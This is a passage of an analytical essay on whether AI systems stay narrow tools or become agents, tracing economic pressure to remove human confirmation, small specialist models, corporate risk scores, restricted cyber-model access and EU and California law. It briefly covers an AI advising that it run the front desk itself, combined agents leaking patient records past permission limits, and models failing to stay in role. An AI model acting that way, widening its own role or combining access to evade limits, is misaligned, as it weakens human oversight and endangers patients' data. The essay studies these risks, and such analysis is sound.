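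The incentive to remove the person grows as the machine improves. Suppose a clinic's model takes 30 seconds to propose a booking and the receptionist takes 30 seconds to confirm it. Removing her halves the time. If a new model needs three seconds, the total is 33 seconds, and removing her makes the process 11 times faster.

People can also become the weaker part of the team. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but according to Gwern, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by the human partners' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People who rarely need to correct a machine also lose the skill to do so.

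*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan will look for the most effective use of its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. If the clinic asked a capable model how to run its front desk more cheaply, the honest answer might well be to let the model run it.

### Choosing what to compute and learn

The technical half of Gwern's argument is that a system that can choose which data to learn from needs less of it. Suppose a program has to find the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 above which every example is positive. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1,000 to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining range each time, so ten are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, for an allowed error of ε, the number of examples needed falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

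Gwern finds similar gains at every level of AI design. Programs can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, and which settings to use in their own training. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that had never come up in human games.

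He also offers a short proof that agents perform at least as well as tools. An agent can always decline to act and so work as a tool, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also concerns only performance, so a clinic could accept it and still prefer the tool for safety.

Most of these choices happen inside a computation or during training. For example, a model can choose which words of a referral letter to focus on without canceling an appointment. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit Gwern describes and still sell a system that only gives advice. But a model also gives better answers if it can search the web, run code and test its own work, and each of those actions can go wrong outside the model.

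The history of language models supports only part of the technical argument. The models acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how Gwern says tool AIs learn. Developers then made them better at reasoning and long tasks with reinforcement learning, the method he associates with agents.

### How the prediction has held up

In 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, a forum thread titled *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* compared his forecast with Gwern's. One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

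That judgement looks even better now. By spring 2025, surveys found that more than half of large IT enterprises used AI agents, and 21% had started within the previous year. In November 2026, Microsoft AI advertised prices low enough to "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work" (*Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). Coding agents now work for hours or days without a person choosing each step.

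Another commenter in the thread pointed out that the agents people were building didn't resemble those in the older theory. A robot run by a language model, if asked to fill a cauldron, would probably just fill it, without flooding the room to make extra sure. The comment is accurate for ordinary requests but less so for models that get stuck, as the security tests of 2026 showed.

Gwern thought that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together might slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, although he expected the pressure to adopt them to continue. Medicine is a plausible example, since a clinic is answerable for what its AI assistant does to patients.

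His argument also implies more autonomy, but not necessarily broader access. RAND models the economics of two extreme cases, one in which AI only assists people and one in which agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. The clinic's assistant fits neither case. It can make all 990 bookings without a receptionist, using only three calendar functions. The clinic has a strong economic reason to stop confirming each booking, but a much weaker one to give the assistant access to the billing system.

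### Small models for small jobs

The pressure to use general models comes mostly from convenience, since a clinic can rent one model that does everything. But cost can favor narrower models, as researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights).

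Belcak and colleagues argue that most agents need a model for only a few repetitive jobs, such as filling in a form in a fixed format, and that a small model fine-tuned for those jobs would do them as well as a large one. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, and fine-tuning the smaller model takes only a few hours of processor time.

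They then looked at three open-source agents and estimated how many of their calls to a large model a specialised small one could handle. MetaGPT imitates a software company, Open Operator automates office workflows, and Cradle operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen. If a share f of calls moves to a model that costs 1/k as much, and all calls cost the same to begin with, the new bill is (1 − f) + f/k of the old one. With k between 10 and 30, this gives:

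| Agent | Calls a small model could handle | New bill, as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Open Operator | 40% | 61–64% |
| MetaGPT | 60% | 42–46% |
| Cradle | 70% | 32–37% |

The shares in the middle column are the researchers' own judgements. They didn't replace the models and measure the results.

The change wouldn't require much planning. A company can record its agent's calls to the large model, remove private data, group similar calls, and fine-tune a small model on each group. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The clinic would have that many within a few months of ordinary use.

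Belcak and colleagues take seriously two objections to the case for small models. A large model serving thousands of customers keeps its processors busy, while a specialised one may sit idle much of the day, so the saving per call can disappear. The industry also has a head start with large models, including an estimated $57 billion invested in the data centres that run them. The researchers consider the first objection unsettled and give no date for when small models might take over.

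The remaining calls are the safety problem. Belcak and colleagues would keep a large model for open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning, and the survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models by default with large ones as a fallback. A request about viruses disguised as a booking is unusual and difficult, so the software might well send it to the large model. The clinic would do better to have a receptionist handle anything its small model can't.

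Small models are usually general models with less ability, so they aren't automatically narrow either. Several of the small models in OffTopicEval were bad at staying in their role.

### Specialists against generalists

Microsoft sells specialised models for programming and cybersecurity. In November 2026, Microsoft AI compared them with general models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The cybersecurity comparison used a test called CyberGymE2E:

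| Specialised model | General model | Quality compared with the general model | Price compared with the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Higher | Under 2% per task |
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | About equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | About equal | 20% |

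The specialist won in cybersecurity. In programming, Opus 5.5 scored about 4% higher than the stronger specialist but costs 20 times as much. Some companies will pay that for software that must not fail, but few would pay it to book appointments, so the market may still favour specialists for routine work.

Microsoft chose these comparisons to sell its models, and they cover two domains with plenty of training data and answers that software can check. We can't infer from them whether a specialist model would do as well at a job with many unusual requests in ordinary English.

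Specialisation also does not make the winning model safe. A cheap system that is very good at cybersecurity is close to Carlsmith's example of a dangerous specialist, since the same skill can be used to find flaws to fix or to exploit. At 2% of the price, an attacker could make 50 attempts for what one would otherwise cost.

### Microsoft's domain-specific plan

Microsoft is also the largest company to have presented specialisation as a safety strategy. Suleyman, who leads its AI division, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that the division aims to build systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on autonomy. He expects a series of focused systems to be easier to contain and align than one that can do everything.

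His main example is MAI-DxO, which diagnosed 85% of the case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors diagnosed about 20%. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that coordinates other models, in this case general ones such as OpenAI's o3. Like the clinic's assistant, it is a narrow system built around general models.

Another of Suleyman's three applications is very broad: a companion for everyone that helps people learn, get things done and feel supported. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race for artificial general intelligence, though Suleyman rejects the framing of a race.

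Microsoft's work since then fits both readings. In October 2026 it announced MAI-Base-2, a general base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active at a time. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软AI负责人*, 2026), Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes the company building its own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries. The products may be specialised, but the company still has to build and guard a very capable general model to produce them.

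Suleyman acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. He calls this a collective action problem and thinks solving it will take coordination among companies and governments.

### Slow adoption

New abilities in a model don't reach a clinic immediately. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, and a product built on one, such as a code editor, is an innovation. Diffusion then requires people to adopt the product and change how they work. He stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

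If he is right, a narrow system may stay narrow for years because nobody has rebuilt the clinic's software or rewritten its procedures, which would give regulators and insurers time to react. *ai is not normal technology* objects that impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption also offers less protection where the software already exists, because once the clinic's assistant can call one function, adding another may take an afternoon.

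### Joining narrow parts

A general system can grow out of narrow parts without anyone deciding to build one. Belcak and colleagues recommend a "Lego-like" design in which a company adds a small specialist model whenever it needs a new skill. The clinic might start with a model for bookings and later add others for letters, bills and ordering supplies. Each would do a bounded job, much like one of Drexler's services.

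Whether the combined system stays narrow depends on what connects its parts. Belcak and colleagues describe two designs. In one, ordinary code decides which model runs and when, so the clinic's system could do only what its programmers had specified. In the other, a language model talks to the user and decides which tools and other models to call. That model can combine the specialized models in ways nobody planned, and the whole system starts to look like a general office agent.

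Testing each specialist model separately provides little evidence about how they behave in combination. Ten specialists can run in 10⁵ = 100,000 different five-step sequences if models can repeat. Permissions also combine. A model that can read patient records but not send anything is fairly safe, and so is one that can send email but not see records. If the first can pass text to the second, the pair can leak the records. A clinic that adds a part should therefore review what the whole system can now reach, even if the new part looks harmless.

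### A company rule that rewards limits

Some companies have written scope into their safety rules. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out NVIDIA's method, which gives each product a model risk score from 1 to 5 on three criteria: its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of the three is the overall score:

MR = max(use, capabilities, autonomy)

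The clinic's assistant scores 3 for its use in healthcare. A general model with a "wide-variety of undefined capabilities" scores 5, and so does an agent that acts without the user's approval. The assistant's overall score is 5, so an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, has to approve a detailed assessment. If the score were 4, the head of a business unit could approve it.

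Ordinary safeguards don't lower the score. A vision system for self-driving cars stays at 3 even if it never makes a mistake. A model at level 5 can drop to 4, however, if its developer tests it within a well-defined set of operating conditions and then technically restricts its use to those conditions. Because the highest score counts, limiting the clinic's assistant to bookings wouldn't be enough by itself. It would also need human oversight, which lowers the autonomy score to 4.

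This rule is sensible, especially in requiring a technical restriction, which a sentence in a system prompt would hardly satisfy. Simkin and colleagues write that restricting use and preventing high autonomy "can dramatically reduce systemic risks", but they give no measurements to support this. In practice, a product that meets the rule can be approved one level lower than it otherwise would be.

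NVIDIA's more detailed score for individual hazards leaves out the number of people harmed, which matters for catastrophic risk. The score multiplies likelihood by severity and by how hard the hazard is to detect or predict, up to a maximum of 64. Severity is the sum of how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, so a sudden, permanent injury gets the same severity score whether it happens to one patient or a million.

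Company rules of this kind are also easy to change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" that leave the decision to the company, and some had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. The grades cover only written commitments, so actual practice could be better or worse.

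### Access for approved purposes

Developers can also restrict a model's most dangerous skills to approved work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and that security professionals can apply for versions with fewer blocks, including Claude Mythos 5.1. The October expansion created three tiers, which a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), lists as Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which covers attacking systems to test them. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter checks on identity and security.

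OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity follows the same pattern. In both cases, the company approves users for a particular purpose but has to rely on its vetting and any later monitoring to keep them to it. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, which should at least help it investigate misuse afterwards.

Governments can impose such limits as well. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. Two weeks later it allowed trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (The News International, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was still restricted at that point. By October, Anthropic listed Fable 5's successor,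 Fable 5.1, among its generally available models.

Access to the Mythos models was first limited to a small group protecting critical software, but now any qualifying security team can apply. There are good reasons to widen access, since defenders need strong tools too. But the change suggests that limits tend to delay wider access. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix flaws before attackers get comparable models.

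### What the law attaches to a purpose

The EU's AI Act gives companies a legal reason to keep a system narrow. Although the Act regulates general-purpose models according to what they can do, its rules for AI systems depend largely on intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Two companies that build on the same model can therefore have very different duties if they specify different uses.

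The Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and sorting emergency patients by urgency. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" and poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The Act's examples include sorting incoming documents into categories and spotting duplicate applications. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a provider that relies on it has to document why the system qualifies. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses on this list.

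Booking ordinary appointments isn't on the list, so the clinic wouldn't need the exemption. If the clinic let the assistant decide which emergency patients to see first, the assistant could become a high-risk system, and it would be hard to argue that ranking patients is a procedural task. A company that changes a system's purpose in this way can also take on the provider's legal duties. These rules deter companies from widening a system's role, but only when the new use is on the list. Giving the assistant access to email might be more dangerous, but it wouldn't change the assistant's legal class.

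Stating a narrow purpose doesn't restrict the model either. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs to have, among other things, a procedure for users who mention suicide. One exemption is based on purpose and covers a bot "used only for customer service", which would normally include the clinic's assistant. Another is based on what the bot can discuss and covers bots in video games only if they are limited to replies about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm.

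The video game exemption is much closer to what safety requires than the customer-service exemption, because it depends on what the bot can discuss rather than what people use it for. If a clinic's assistant will chat all night, a lonely patient can use it for companionship even though the clinic calls it customer service. A court might decide that the exemption no longer applies, but only after the patient has used the bot this way.

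Rules about purpose also apply least to a developer's own use of its models. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the EU's law covers such use. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which arguably includes using it themselves. But it excludes systems made solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product's release. A developer whose agents design the next model could try to rely on either exclusion.

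California's SB 53 is clearer, requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Developers must publish a framework explaining how they do this. Stelling and colleagues note that breaking its own framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law therefore covers internal use, where a clinic's limits don't apply, but a developer can reduce its exposure to these penalties by committing to less in its framework.
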